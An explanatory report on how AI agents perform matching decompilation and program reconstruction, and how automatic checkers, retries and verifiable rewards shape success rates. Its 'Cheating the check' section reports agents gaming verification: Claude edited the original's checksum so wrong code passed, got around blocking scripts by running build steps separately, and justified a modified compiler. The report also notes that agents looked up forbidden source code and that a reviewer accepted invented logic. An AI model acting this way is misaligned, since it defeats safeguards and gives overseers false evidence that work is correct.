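The jump in late November probably happened because Lewis began using the loop and did most of this work with a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. In a brief trial, Opus matched five of seven functions that the older Sonnet 4.5 had failed to match.

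### The functions that resisted

When the project reached 58%, all the remaining functions were hard, and sorting them by difficulty no longer helped. Lewis explains in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that he then prioritized functions resembling one the project had already matched. Claude could use the solved function to see how a particular stretch of assembly corresponds to C code.

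Lewis measured similarity in two ways. His own score combined features such as short sequences of instructions, control flow and patterns of memory access. A simpler tool, Coddog, counts how many instructions to insert, delete or replace to turn one function into the other, ignoring registers and values. The two methods gave different closest matches for 91% of the remaining functions, and Lewis kept both. He also had Claude tidy its earlier work, because code full of awkward memory arithmetic made a poor example for the next function.

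These changes took the project to about 75%. Lewis made several of them at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the similarity search, or how much Claude was adapting known answers rather than working out new ones.

In early January, 157 of the game's 2,995 functions remained unmatched. These functions, about 5% of the total, seem to have held a quarter of the code. Length and graphics code were among the main obstacles. Claude gave up almost immediately on functions of more than 1,000 instructions. The graphics code used macros, short names that the preprocessor expands into long calculations on individual bits, and the compiler had then rearranged the results. Mathematical functions also caused trouble. One had only 86 instructions, and Lewis knew that it computed an inverse square root, but neither he nor Claude could match it for months.

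More attempts helped a little. Of the functions that Claude matched, 85% took 28 attempts or fewer, and one took 87. Lewis reduced the number of unmatched functions to 124 and thought progress might have stopped for good.

Progress resumed within months, and in May 2026 Lewis announced in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that every function had a match. Human experts had contributed a lot to the last ten functions, and Lewis considered the community more important than any model. Of the models, OpenAI's Codex 5.5 seemed to do best on those ten, although Codex had disappointed him the previous autumn.

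The first Snowboard Kids game then took 84 days to decompile, compared with 596 for the sequel. The first game was smaller, with 2,145 functions, and Lewis had nearly two years of experience and good tools from the start. In *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (2026), Lewis estimates that about 4.8% of the commits with new matches involved expert help. He also points out that a skilled human team can work as fast. One such team decompiled *Pilotwings 64*, which has 16% fewer functions but more code, in 74 days.

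### The same 60 functions, run again and again

Lewis kept changing his models and methods while the remaining functions got harder, so his progress chart can't show how much the models contributed. *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, published in the newsletter GambiConf, reports a more controlled test on 30 functions from *Sonic Advance 3*, a Game Boy Advance game, and 30 from *Animal Forest*, a Nintendo 64 game. Each set had ten easy, ten medium and ten hard functions, as rated by a scoring method based on Lewis's.

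A program called Mizuchi put every function through the same steps. First m2c, a traditional decompiler designed for matching, wrote a draft. If the draft didn't match, a permuter repeatedly made small random edits and checked the results. If that failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had up to 12 attempts, each with a time limit. Its prompt contained the type definitions the function probably used and up to five similar functions with their solutions. After each failure it received the compiler's errors or a report on the differences.

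The full process matched an average of 74% of the functions over three runs per game. Of the 60 functions, 41 matched in every run, 12 in none, and 7 in some. Nearly half of the matches in Claude's phase came on the first attempt. A function that was unmatched after three attempts had about a one in four chance of matching later.

Without the model, the traditional tools matched none of the *Sonic Advance 3* functions and four or five of those from *Animal Forest*. The success rate with the model is still about 72% if those functions are excluded. Lewis got a similar result with m2c, which exactly matched 17 of 1,830 functions from the first *Snowboard Kids*. A perfect checker therefore isn't enough to make an ordinary decompiler good at matching.

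Claude needed the checker as well. It could compile a draft and look at the assembly, but it couldn't run the byte comparison before submitting, and it often thought it had a perfect match when it didn't. In 49 cases it submitted code identical to an earlier attempt.

The 74% may be too low for Sonnet 4.6, because Anthropic's service slowed to a fifth of its earlier speed and many attempts ran out of time. But the developer also excluded functions that the tools couldn't handle and deliberately chose games that still had easy functions left, which may have raised the figure.

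GambiConf's *Fable 5* repeats the test with a stronger Anthropic model, which had only six attempts per function. Fable 5 matched every function that Sonnet had matched reliably, plus five of the 12 that Sonnet had always missed, all within three attempts. It cost roughly four times as much, but the tools and the checker were the same, so the improvement shows that the model's own ability matters a great deal.

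### Klonoa and the projects of autumn 2026

In both cases so far, Claude started from a project that people had already set up. GambiConf's developer then began one from scratch for *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes the work up to the point where 51% of the code matched.

Much of the early work was finding the functions. A disassembler found 93, Ghidra added about 300, and Claude helped bring the total to 663. About a fifth of them were hard to spot because no instruction calls them directly, and the program instead looks up their addresses in a table while it runs. Mistakes at this stage made later work impossible. If someone split one function into two, the first half had no return instruction, and no ordinary C function would compile to it.

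The developer also had to identify the compiler. The game came out in July 2001, which ruled out two popular compilers released later. A third, agbcc, reproduced some simple functions from clean C code, so the project adopted it.

Claude then selected functions in batches. Asmlift, a new decompiler that the developer had built with AI, wrote the first draft, and Claude continued from there. After a match, Claude could run the game in an emulator to work out better variable names. Other agents reviewed the code, and the developer read a report and decided what to improve. A volunteer, testyourmine, had matched many functions by hand. That code was much cleaner than Claude's and gave Claude a better standard to follow.

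By November 2026 fans had decompiled at least 99% of the game, according to Read Only Memo's *Decompilation projects and N64 Recompiled list*. Several other projects were complete or nearly so:

- tangOS decomps, a group that hosts matching projects, reports about 98% of the functions and 91% of the code bytes for *Super Mario 64 DS*.
- The *re4* project by adonis-singh describes itself as a complete, byte-identical decompilation of a test version of *Resident Evil 4*.
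- Ernicke, in *Mission erfüllt* (2026), reports that *GoldenEye 007* reached 100% in August, almost ten years after the project began.

Volunteers decompiled whole games long before language models could help, so a finished project doesn't prove that a model did the work. The model's role is clearer in a project for *Tales of Symphonia*. In August, the project's developer said on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that about 3,400 of 4,800 functions matched and that all the code came from AI.

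The largest documented effort also shows the risk of working without a checker. Maurice Heumann and several others used agents to reconstruct a first-person shooter. *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, from Tom's Hardware, identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009. Heumann (2026) reports in *500+ Billion Tokens Later* that the agents decompiled about 80% of it in the first month. The rebuilt game started, showed its menu and loaded maps.

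The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic, removed other parts that seemed unnecessary, and replaced simple memory reads with much slower table lookups. Another agent reviewed their work but tended to accept the justifications in the first agents' comments. Heumann's team had asked for modernised, portable code as well as accuracy, so the reviewer had no firm standard for deciding which changes were errors.

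The team then postponed the modernisation and added an automatic check of each function against the original. By October, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte. The agents had also had more time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the check. Still, a month of visible progress had earlier wrongly convinced the team that the code was good.

### Cheating the check

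Agents sometimes pass a byte comparison without decompiling anything. The easiest way is to paste the original assembly into a C file, which many compilers allow. Lewis doesn't regard this as a real match, though the finished Snowboard Kids 2 code still contains a few embedded instructions that force the compiler to use a particular register.

Claude once failed to match a function and changed the stored checksum of the original game so that the wrong version would pass. Lewis had to throw away all the work Claude had done since. He added scripts to block such edits, but Claude got around some of them. For example, when it could not use the build command, it ran the command's steps one by one.

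In the Klonoa project, Claude made a modified copy of the compiler, arguing that some details of the original game were impossible to reproduce in C. The developer found it plausible that such an early game had used an unknown older version of the compiler, but more experienced decompilers quickly rejected the idea. Heumann's agents also tried to cheat when he introduced his check, according to Tom's Hardware.

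In the checksum and compiler cases, the comparison worked correctly, but the agent had changed something the comparison relied on. Mizuchi reduces this risk by letting Claude submit only C code. The comparison itself can also miss errors. A function's machine code contains addresses that the linker fills in later, and a simple comparison ignores them, so code that calls the wrong function may pass. The *Super Mario 64 DS* project reconstructs the linked program to catch this.

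### What the person and the model each supplied

Lewis supplied nearly everything in his loop except the C code. He chose the goal, identified the probable compiler from patterns in the instructions, and decided how to order the functions and when Claude should stop. He also provided the tools, which he designed around Claude's weaknesses, and later the solved examples. For instance, the build tool printed a reminder that a checksum mismatch counts as a failure, because Claude tended to misjudge the outcome.

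Claude read the assembly, guessed what the programmer had written, and decided what to change when the bytes differed. This is most of the intellectual work on an individual function. The ordering and the stopping rule affect only which functions Claude tries and how much effort it wastes, but the solved examples can contain part of the answer.

Models have since taken on more of the work. Claude wrote first versions of most of Lewis's tools, and in the Klonoa project it also wrote the build files, found functions and chose which to attempt. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* (2026) presents a system that automatically ranks functions, writes prompts and accepts a commit only if the measured match improves. People still review the code, decide questions of style and law, and need to recognise bad excuses, as the modified compiler showed.

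### Is matching a form of understanding?

Some reverse engineers doubt that success at matching has much bearing on their own work. In a Hacker News discussion of Lewis's second post, one commenter noted that Lewis had given Claude good rules of thumb and a very specific goal. The commenter wrote that experienced reverse engineers get similar results under those conditions, but that a model still could not give a non-expert an understanding of an unfamiliar program from a single request. The comment dates from December 2025 and that limit may no longer hold, but matching a program's code is still a different goal from understanding the program.

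Lewis largely accepts it. In the same post he wrote that a byte-perfect but ugly match is not much more useful than the original assembly for understanding or modifying the game. After Snowboard Kids 2 reached 100%, many functions still had machine-generated names. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is Recompiled* (2026), Lewis gives the example of a field named only "unk78C". He expects people to work out what such fields mean when they want to change something specific, such as a timer or the rules for items.

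The reply is that matching requires exact inference about the compiler, which understanding the code does not. Lewis found with the first Snowboard Kids that the hard part was usually working out how the programmer had written a function in C, rather than what the function did. That game's compiler, IDO, transforms code in several passes, and a tiny change in the source can alter which registers it uses throughout the function. Another Hacker News commenter described projects in which a change to one function stopped five others from matching. Ordinary tests of behaviour don't require this precision, because they accept any code that gives the right results.

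Some of this work may not count as inference, because random edits can sometimes complete a match. In the *Animal Forest* runs, the permuter helped match seven functions, mostly by altering code that Claude had written. But the permuter needs a nearly correct draft, and Lewis says that he and the agents usually got one by first working out what the function did. Matching therefore seems to require some understanding of each function, though not of its purpose in the game. The inverse square root example shows that understanding a function correctly may not be enough to match it.

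Claude's attempts to play Klonoa suggest that its wider understanding was uneven. It mistook the black screen after the character's death for the entrance to a new area. It noticed that a number fell whenever the character was hit, but explained this with a rule from the Sonic games. Yet it also discovered, unprompted, a minigame that had gone unnoticed for 25 years. To reach it, a player holds Up while opening the screen for clearing saved data, then presses Select. The developer first assumed that Claude had made the minigame up, but it was real.

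## How an automatic check raises success rates

Claude needed dozens of drafts to decompile some functions in Snowboard Kids 2. An automatic byte comparison rejected the failed drafts, so nobody had to read them. The resulting success rate therefore reflects the checker as well as the model.

### What makes a task checkable

A task is checkable if a cheap and fairly reliable automatic procedure can judge its outputs. How much the checker helps depends on five properties:

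- It costs little to run, so the solver can afford many attempts.
- It is fast, so the solver doesn't wait long between attempts.
- It is reliable, meaning that it rarely accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.
- It is informative, meaning that its output helps to locate the error.
- It is available to the solver during the work, and not only to whoever grades the result afterwards.

The checkers used in decompilation differ a good deal on these points.

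| Checker | Time per draft | Wrong code it accepts | Information after a failure | Usable with only the binary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | seconds | a lot | error messages | yes |
| Supplied tests | seconds | some | failing inputs, expected and actual outputs | rarely, because tests usually come with the source |
| Fuzzing against the binary | minutes | less | an input on which draft and original differ | yes, if the binary can run |
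| Byte comparison | seconds | almost none | the instructions that differ | yes, if the compiler is known |
| Similarity to the original source | seconds | varies | a score | no |

Decompilation is unusual because anyone who can run the original binary can use it to find the right output for any input. For most new software, someone first has to decide what the right output should be.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Checking a Sudoku is much quicker than solving it, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and testing a new diet takes years even though proposing one takes a moment. Writing an answer key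 or a thorough set of tests in advance can make a task easier to check.

Wei's list of what makes a task checkable is slightly different. People must agree on what a good answer is, and the check must be fast, work on many answers at once and track quality closely. Ideally, it also gives a graded score. The list doesn't require the check to be available during the work, probably because Wei is mainly concerned with training. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argued the same year that a neural network can become very good at a task it can practise.

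The evidence for the law is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so few are available for comparison.

### Turning retries into success

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

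1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.2 and k is 10, the chance of ten failures is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 89%.

If a model is right 20% of the time on a single try, a perfect checker raises its success rate to 89% over ten independent tries, because it identifies a correct answer whenever the model produces one. Without a checker, the model has no good way to choose among the ten answers, and a random choice would still be right only 20% of the time.

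Without a checker, one can take the model's most common answer, but this can miss many problems the model is able to solve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With enough tries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model from Meta, gave at least one right answer to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

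The formula also shows that the checker can explain only part of a success. If p is one in a million, the chance that any of 1,000 tries succeeds is only about 0.1%. Random C code would almost never compile to the right bytes, so a model that matches a function within ten or twenty drafts must already be proposing code close to the original.

### Why ten tries are worth less than the formula suggests

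Real tries are rarely independent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the rates Iyengar measured for each problem give 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, so extra tries on those rarely helped. Adding a second model may not help much either. Gemma-7B, a Google model of similar size, tended to fail on the same problems, and the two models' solve rates correlated at 0.80.

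GambiConf's test of matching decompilation on 60 functions shows the same pattern. If every function had had the average 74% chance of matching in each of the three runs, about 24 would have matched every time and one would have failed every time. In fact, 41 matched every time and 12 failed every time. Most of the failures therefore came from functions that were too hard for this model and its tools, not from bad luck.

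A model that sees a compiler error or a failing input can use that information in its next try, so its chance of success may rise from one try to the next. This makes informative checkers valuable. But more turns and tools don't always help. Liu and colleagues, who built AutoDecompiler, also tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex on decompilation. On HumanEval, its code passed the tests 66% of the time, compared with 60% for the same GPT-5.6 model in a single pass. On MBPP, another collection of short programming exercises, the agent scored 52%, compared with 56% for the single pass. An agent built on DeepSeek-V4 gained 22 percentage points on HumanEval and almost nothing on MBPP.

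### Recovering from errors in long tasks

Retries matter even more in long tasks, where one mistake can spoil everything that follows. If a task has 200 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.98^200, or less than 2%.

Suppose a checker examines every step and the model can retry a failed step up to five times. A step then fails permanently only if all six tries fail. The chance of that is 0.02^6, or less than one in ten billion, so the whole task almost always succeeds. Even one retry per step would raise the overall success rate to about 92%.

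These figures again assume that all failures are due to chance. Suppose instead that half of them come from steps the model can never get right, so that each step has a 1% chance of being impossible for it. Retries could then never raise the overall success rate above 0.99^200, or about 13%.

A matching project limits this problem because each function has its own check. A function that still doesn't match after fifty attempts can stay in assembly while work continues on the others. Many other tasks are harder to split into parts that can be checked separately.

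*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that corrected errors at every step without an outside checker. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and the system got every move right. For each move, it made fresh requests to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and supplied the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. It collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

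The mathematics resembles that of retries. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

where k is the required lead. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes.

Voting works only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. The first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers made such cases rarer, but one move still took 18 rounds. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because the prompt included the strategy and every step had one right answer.

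### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Suppose a model solves a hard task 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 tries, the checker accepts all 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 595 accepted answers, or about 17%, are right.

More tries cannot improve that share. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits a randomly chosen accepted answer. Let a be the chance that a try is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance of submitting a right answer after N tries is

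(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the part in the large brackets approaches 1 and success levels off at a / s, the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.0595.

| Tries | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Finds nothing to submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | under 1% |

After 100 tries, the system nearly always has an answer to submit, but that answer is usually wrong. If the model were right 20% of the time, 83% of the answers accepted by the same checker would be right.

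Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this difference between weak and strong models. They had models write many solutions to the HumanEval exercises, kept those that passed the standard tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on those. The weaker the model, the more often its passing solutions were wrong. For some weak models, even unlimited tries could not match a single try by GPT-4o. Poor tests on a minority of the exercises caused most of the effect.

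Stroebl and colleagues then gave each right answer one point and subtracted points for each wrong one that passed the check. The best number of tries was often below ten, even though they subtracted nothing for extra tries. When a wrong answer lost more points than a right one earned, the best number of tries for a weak model could be zero. A wrong decompilation can hide a vulnerability, so for a security analyst it may well do more harm than a right one does good.

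The models in that study are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model. A stronger model is right more often, but its mistakes may be harder to catch. Iyengar found that tests on three coding benchmarks accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from more capable models.

Hard tasks are risky for the same reason weak models are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a study in which human experts regraded math answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The more tries a problem had needed before the checker accepted an answer, the larger the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

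In Decompile-Diverge, 4.9% of accepted outputs were wrong. This figure corresponds to the 83% in the example, not the 5%. It was low partly because the tools got many of these short functions right to begin with. If a tool kept retrying its hardest functions until the supplied tests passed, the share would probably rise.

Byte comparison accepts almost no wrong code, so a match on the 87th attempt is as trustworthy as a match on the first. It also rejects many programs that behave correctly, but this mostly means the search takes longer. If a model is right 20% of the time and the checker rejects half of its right answers, the model still has a 65% chance of getting a match within ten independent tries.

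A second checker can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two independent checkers that each accept 5% of wrong answers would both accept only 0.25% of them. In the example, this would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 80%. In practice, checkers often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 MATH problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

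### Checkers as a source of rewards

A checker can also improve the model itself by supplying the rewards for reinforcement learning, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SK2Decompile and AutoDecompiler both do this with the GRPO algorithm. The model makes several attempts at the same function, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that function.

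Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SK2Decompile*, divide decompilation between two models. One recovers the structure of the code, with placeholders such as var1 and type1 where names should be. The other replaces the placeholders with meaningful names. Liu, Raff and Micinski print the reward for the structure model as follows:

- r_struct = 0.0, if the IR does not compile
- r_struct = 1.0 + r_ph, if the IR compiles
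- r_ph = |I_gen ∩ I_IR| / |I_gen ∪ I_IR|

The intermediate representation (IR) is the code with placeholders. I_gen is the set of placeholders in the model's output, and I_IR is the set in the correct version. r_ph is the number of placeholders in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, if the correct version has four placeholders and the output has three of these and one other, r_ph is 3/5, and the output earns 1.6 if it compiles.

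This reward is computed without running the code, so an output that subtracts where the original adds can still earn the maximum of 2.0 if it compiles and contains exactly the right placeholders. The naming model's reward doesn't depend on behaviour either, because it comes from a small model that scores how similar the finished code and the original source are in meaning.

Tan and colleagues explain that writing tests for real programs and reproducing the environments they run in would often be impractical. Training with their limited reward still raised the structure model's test pass rate from 63% to 69% on HumanEval and from 47% to 57% on MBPP. This is plausible because code must compile before it can pass a test, so a model that makes fewer compilation errors will usually pass more tests.

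AutoDecompiler was the more expensive project in this respect, because Liu and colleagues added test cases to 10,000 training functions. The main part of its reward has four levels:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1 |
| Compiles, but crashes or runs out of time | −0.6 |
| Runs, but gives a wrong output | −0.3 |
| Passes all the tests | 1 |

The intermediate reward levels help because GRPO learns from differences between attempts. Suppose that of four attempts at a hard function, one does not compile, one crashes and two give wrong outputs. If the reward depended only on passing, all four would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. With the graded reward, the two that run to the end score above average, so the model can improve before it has ever solved the function.

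To measure the effect of this training, Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with an earlier version that had learned only from examples. Both versions got up to three rounds of feedback per function. For the model with 6.7 billion parameters, the pass rate rose from 73% to 94% on HumanEval but only from 62% to 65% on MBPP. It is unclear why the gains differed, though the team chose the weights of the reward's components using HumanEval scores, which may have favoured that benchmark slightly. The feedback also seems to have come from the same tests that determined the score. If so, the 94% measures how often three rounds are enough to pass a known set of tests, which is an easier standard than behavioural agreement.

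Smaller parts of AutoDecompiler's reward compare the output with the original source code, including its data flow, or how values pass from one variable to another. In an experiment with a small version of the model, removing the data-flow comparison lowered the HumanEval score from 73% to 61%, and removing the compilation and test results lowered it to 62%, so both signals mattered. The comparison works only in training, when the source code is available.

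### Tasks that a model can check by itself

The difference between checking in training and checking during the work is central to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and SWE stands for software engineering. Greenblatt divides tasks into three classes by who can check the result. Applied to decompilation, they might look like this:

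| Who can easily check the result | Example |
|---|---|
| The model, while it works | whether the code compiles to the original bytes |
| The developers, in training or evaluation, but not the model | whether the names fit those in the original source |
| Neither | whether a description of the program would help an analyst |

Greenblatt thinks that models do far better when they can check their own work than when only developers can check it, and that performance drops much less if developers then lose that ability too. During training, developers can reward a model for good names as well as for matching bytes. If Greenblatt is right, most of the advantage of a checkable task comes from retries and error recovery during the work rather than from training.

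He also estimates the advantage for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. He puts the time horizon at 50% success on these tasks at about 20 times the horizon on the test tasks of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. He had expected a factor of about four, and the difference was one reason he changed his forecasts. He estimated that the public models of March 2026 had a time horizon on these tasks of between a month and several years of human work.

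His explanation is that a model can write a set of tests and then improve its program against them for a very long time. It may make poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them, and few are fatal. A model that found and fixed all its mistakes could complete a task of any length.

Greenblatt based this partly on his own experiments. He set agents to work on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two preparing and gave the agents some reminders to keep going. They did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On an AI research task where progress depended more on good ideas, the agents achieved the equivalent of a few days to a little over a week. He found models especially good at writing replacements for existing programs. This fits the explanation, because the existing program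 shows what the right output is, much as the binary does in decompilation.

Greenblatt predicted that at the end of 2026 the horizon would be years to decades at 50% success, but probably only hours or days at 90%. Random mistakes can't explain this gap. If a model made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, the length of task it finished half the time would be only 6.6 times the length it finished 90% of the time, but a working year is about 250 times as long as a working day. Greenblatt's explanation is that some tasks are much harder for the model than others of the same length. If so, a 50% horizon of a year would mean that the model reliably does some year-long tasks and reliably fails at others, so retrying a failed task may not help much.

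All these estimates are informal. Greenblatt does not name the two software projects, the human working times are his own guesses, and he calls several of his conclusions tentative. A year of work may also consist of hundreds of small repairs that different people could make without understanding the whole program. Completing it would then be weak evidence that the model can handle a single problem that takes a year to think through.

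Even METR's more careful measurements are imprecise, with error bars of about a factor of two in each direction and larger ones for the newest models at the time (METR, 2026). METR also finds that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. A factor of 20 between two kinds of task is therefore not surprising in itself, and it need not all come from checking. Greenblatt attributes his factor partly to how easily a model can improve the work in small steps, and partly to METR's remaining unsolved tasks, which he considers atypical of software engineering.

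## Checkable tasks that leave more choices open

A task can be easy to check and still leave the solver many decisions. Matching decompilation has a very reliable check and leaves very few decisions, so success at it doesn't show which of the two helps models more. On checkable tasks that leave more choices open, models should also do well if the check is the main reason they succeed at decompilation, and much worse if the lack of choices helps them more.

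### What makes a task constrained

In a constrained task, the goal, the inputs and the pieces are settled in advance, so the solver has few choices. Four features make a task more constrained:

- The specification is complete, so every possible result is definitely right or definitely wrong, even if finding out which is expensive.
- The work falls into small pieces that hardly depend on each other.
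- The solver has all the necessary information from the start.
- Known methods are enough, and nobody has to think of anything new.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a task can have some without the others. Whether the task is checkable is a separate matter.

| Task | Cheap, reliable check? | Complete specification? | Small, independent pieces? | All information at hand? | Known methods enough? |
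|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one function | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the compiler is known | usually |
| Describing a short function in a sentence | no | mostly | yes | mostly | yes |
| Rebuilding a program from its behaviour | mostly | yes | partly | no, the solver has to look for it | usually |
| Proving an open conjecture | yes, in a proof checker | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Designing a new product | no | no | partly | no | sometimes |

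A program can check a finished proof of an open conjecture, even though nobody knows in advance what the proof will look like. Describing a function is a more constrained task, but the description is hard to check automatically.

### A proof with no plan to follow

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from 2009, is about functions of many inputs, each of which is either +1 or −1. It applies when the function is a polynomial of degree d, its value is always between 0 and 1, and its variance over random inputs is at least ε. An input's influence is a measure of how much flipping that input changes the function's value on average. According to the conjecture, at least one input must have an influence of at least roughly a fixed power of ε/d, however many inputs there are.

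This matters for quantum computing because if a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer could read an influential input, simplify the polynomial and repeat. For yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, the quantum computer therefore cannot need exponentially fewer reads than the ordinary one.

The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in early November 2026. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, certified the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026)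 that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

Lean's check is about as reliable as a byte comparison, provided that the formal statement expresses the conjecture. The goal was also completely specified. But nobody had divided the problem into manageable steps, and years of work with known methods had not solved it, so a lack of choices can't explain this success. It is much harder to say how often such attempts succeed, because companies tend to announce only the problems their systems solve.

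### MirrorCode

Rebuilding a whole program leaves more choices open than matching a function but fewer than proving a conjecture. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents can do this. In both, an agent can run the original program any number of times but cannot read its code, and it must write a new program that behaves the same way.

The aim resembles that of decompilation, but the agent has less information. A decompiler has the assembly for every branch, including those that only unusual inputs reach. An agent that can only run the program will miss these branches unless it tries inputs that reach them. It also has to divide the new program into files and functions without seeing the original's structure.

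Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed one of the benchmarks with METR. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes the benchmark's 25 target programs, which include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression, cryptography and bioinformatics. The agent gets the program's documentation and many of the test cases, and it can score its draft on those tests without ending the session. Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average, so a program that only stores the answers to the visible tests will fail. Scoring takes place in a separate environment without the original program, so the new program cannot call it.

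The output has to match exactly, including error messages. Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and a task counts as solved only if all of them pass.

Claude Opus 4.7 came very close to this standard on gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case of a rarely used command for date annotations, so they do not strictly count as solutions. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, and even two working weeks are nearly six times as long as 14 hours.

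Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark in June, with Opus 4.7 leading at 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the tested models could reliably rebuild small programs such as uuid, but none rebuilt any of the large ones. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Failed attempts usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. According to Epoch AI, the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

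The targets are public programs, so the models may have seen some of their source code in training, though Epoch AI thinks memorisation does not dominate the results.

### ProgramBench

The other benchmark, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It contains 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The agent may use any programming language.

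Yang and colleagues forbade decompilation and set the file permissions so that an agent could run the program but not read it. They also cut off internet access. When they allowed it in a test, a panel of nine model judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts as cheating, mostly for looking up source code. The judges often disagreed about borderline cases, such as reading the source code of a library the program uses.

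An agent with access to the original source code wrote most of the tests. It measured which lines the tests reached and added tests for the lines they missed. One test for the compression program zstd compresses random data, overwrites a byte in the middle, and requires the program to detect the damage. The models being evaluated never saw the tests.

Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, and none solved any program completely. The best, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

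Scores have risen since then. A week after the launch, GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve one of the 200 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with Yang. The evaluation company Vals AI reports in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, solved 14 programs (7%). It ranked third of 66 models. Copies of the company's leaderboard on other websites show a best score of 19% in November. Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 at its maximum effort setting, so some of the gain since May may come from more computing rather than a better model. These results do show that the hidden tests don't make every task impossible.

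### Why the benchmarks first disagreed

Opus 4.7 was tested on both benchmarks in the spring and early summer of 2026. It solved more than half of the tasks in MirrorCode and none in ProgramBench, so the difference in results must come from the tasks and the test conditions.

| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | about two thirds | none |
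| Limits on each attempt | 1 billion tokens, except for large programs; no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Standard for a solution | all tests pass | all tests pass |
| Solved by Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Program size does not fully explain the gap. The largest program in ProgramBench has 2.7 million lines of code, far more than any program a model had rebuilt. But the median is 8,635 lines, about half the size of gotree, and the models solved none of the programs at or below the median either.

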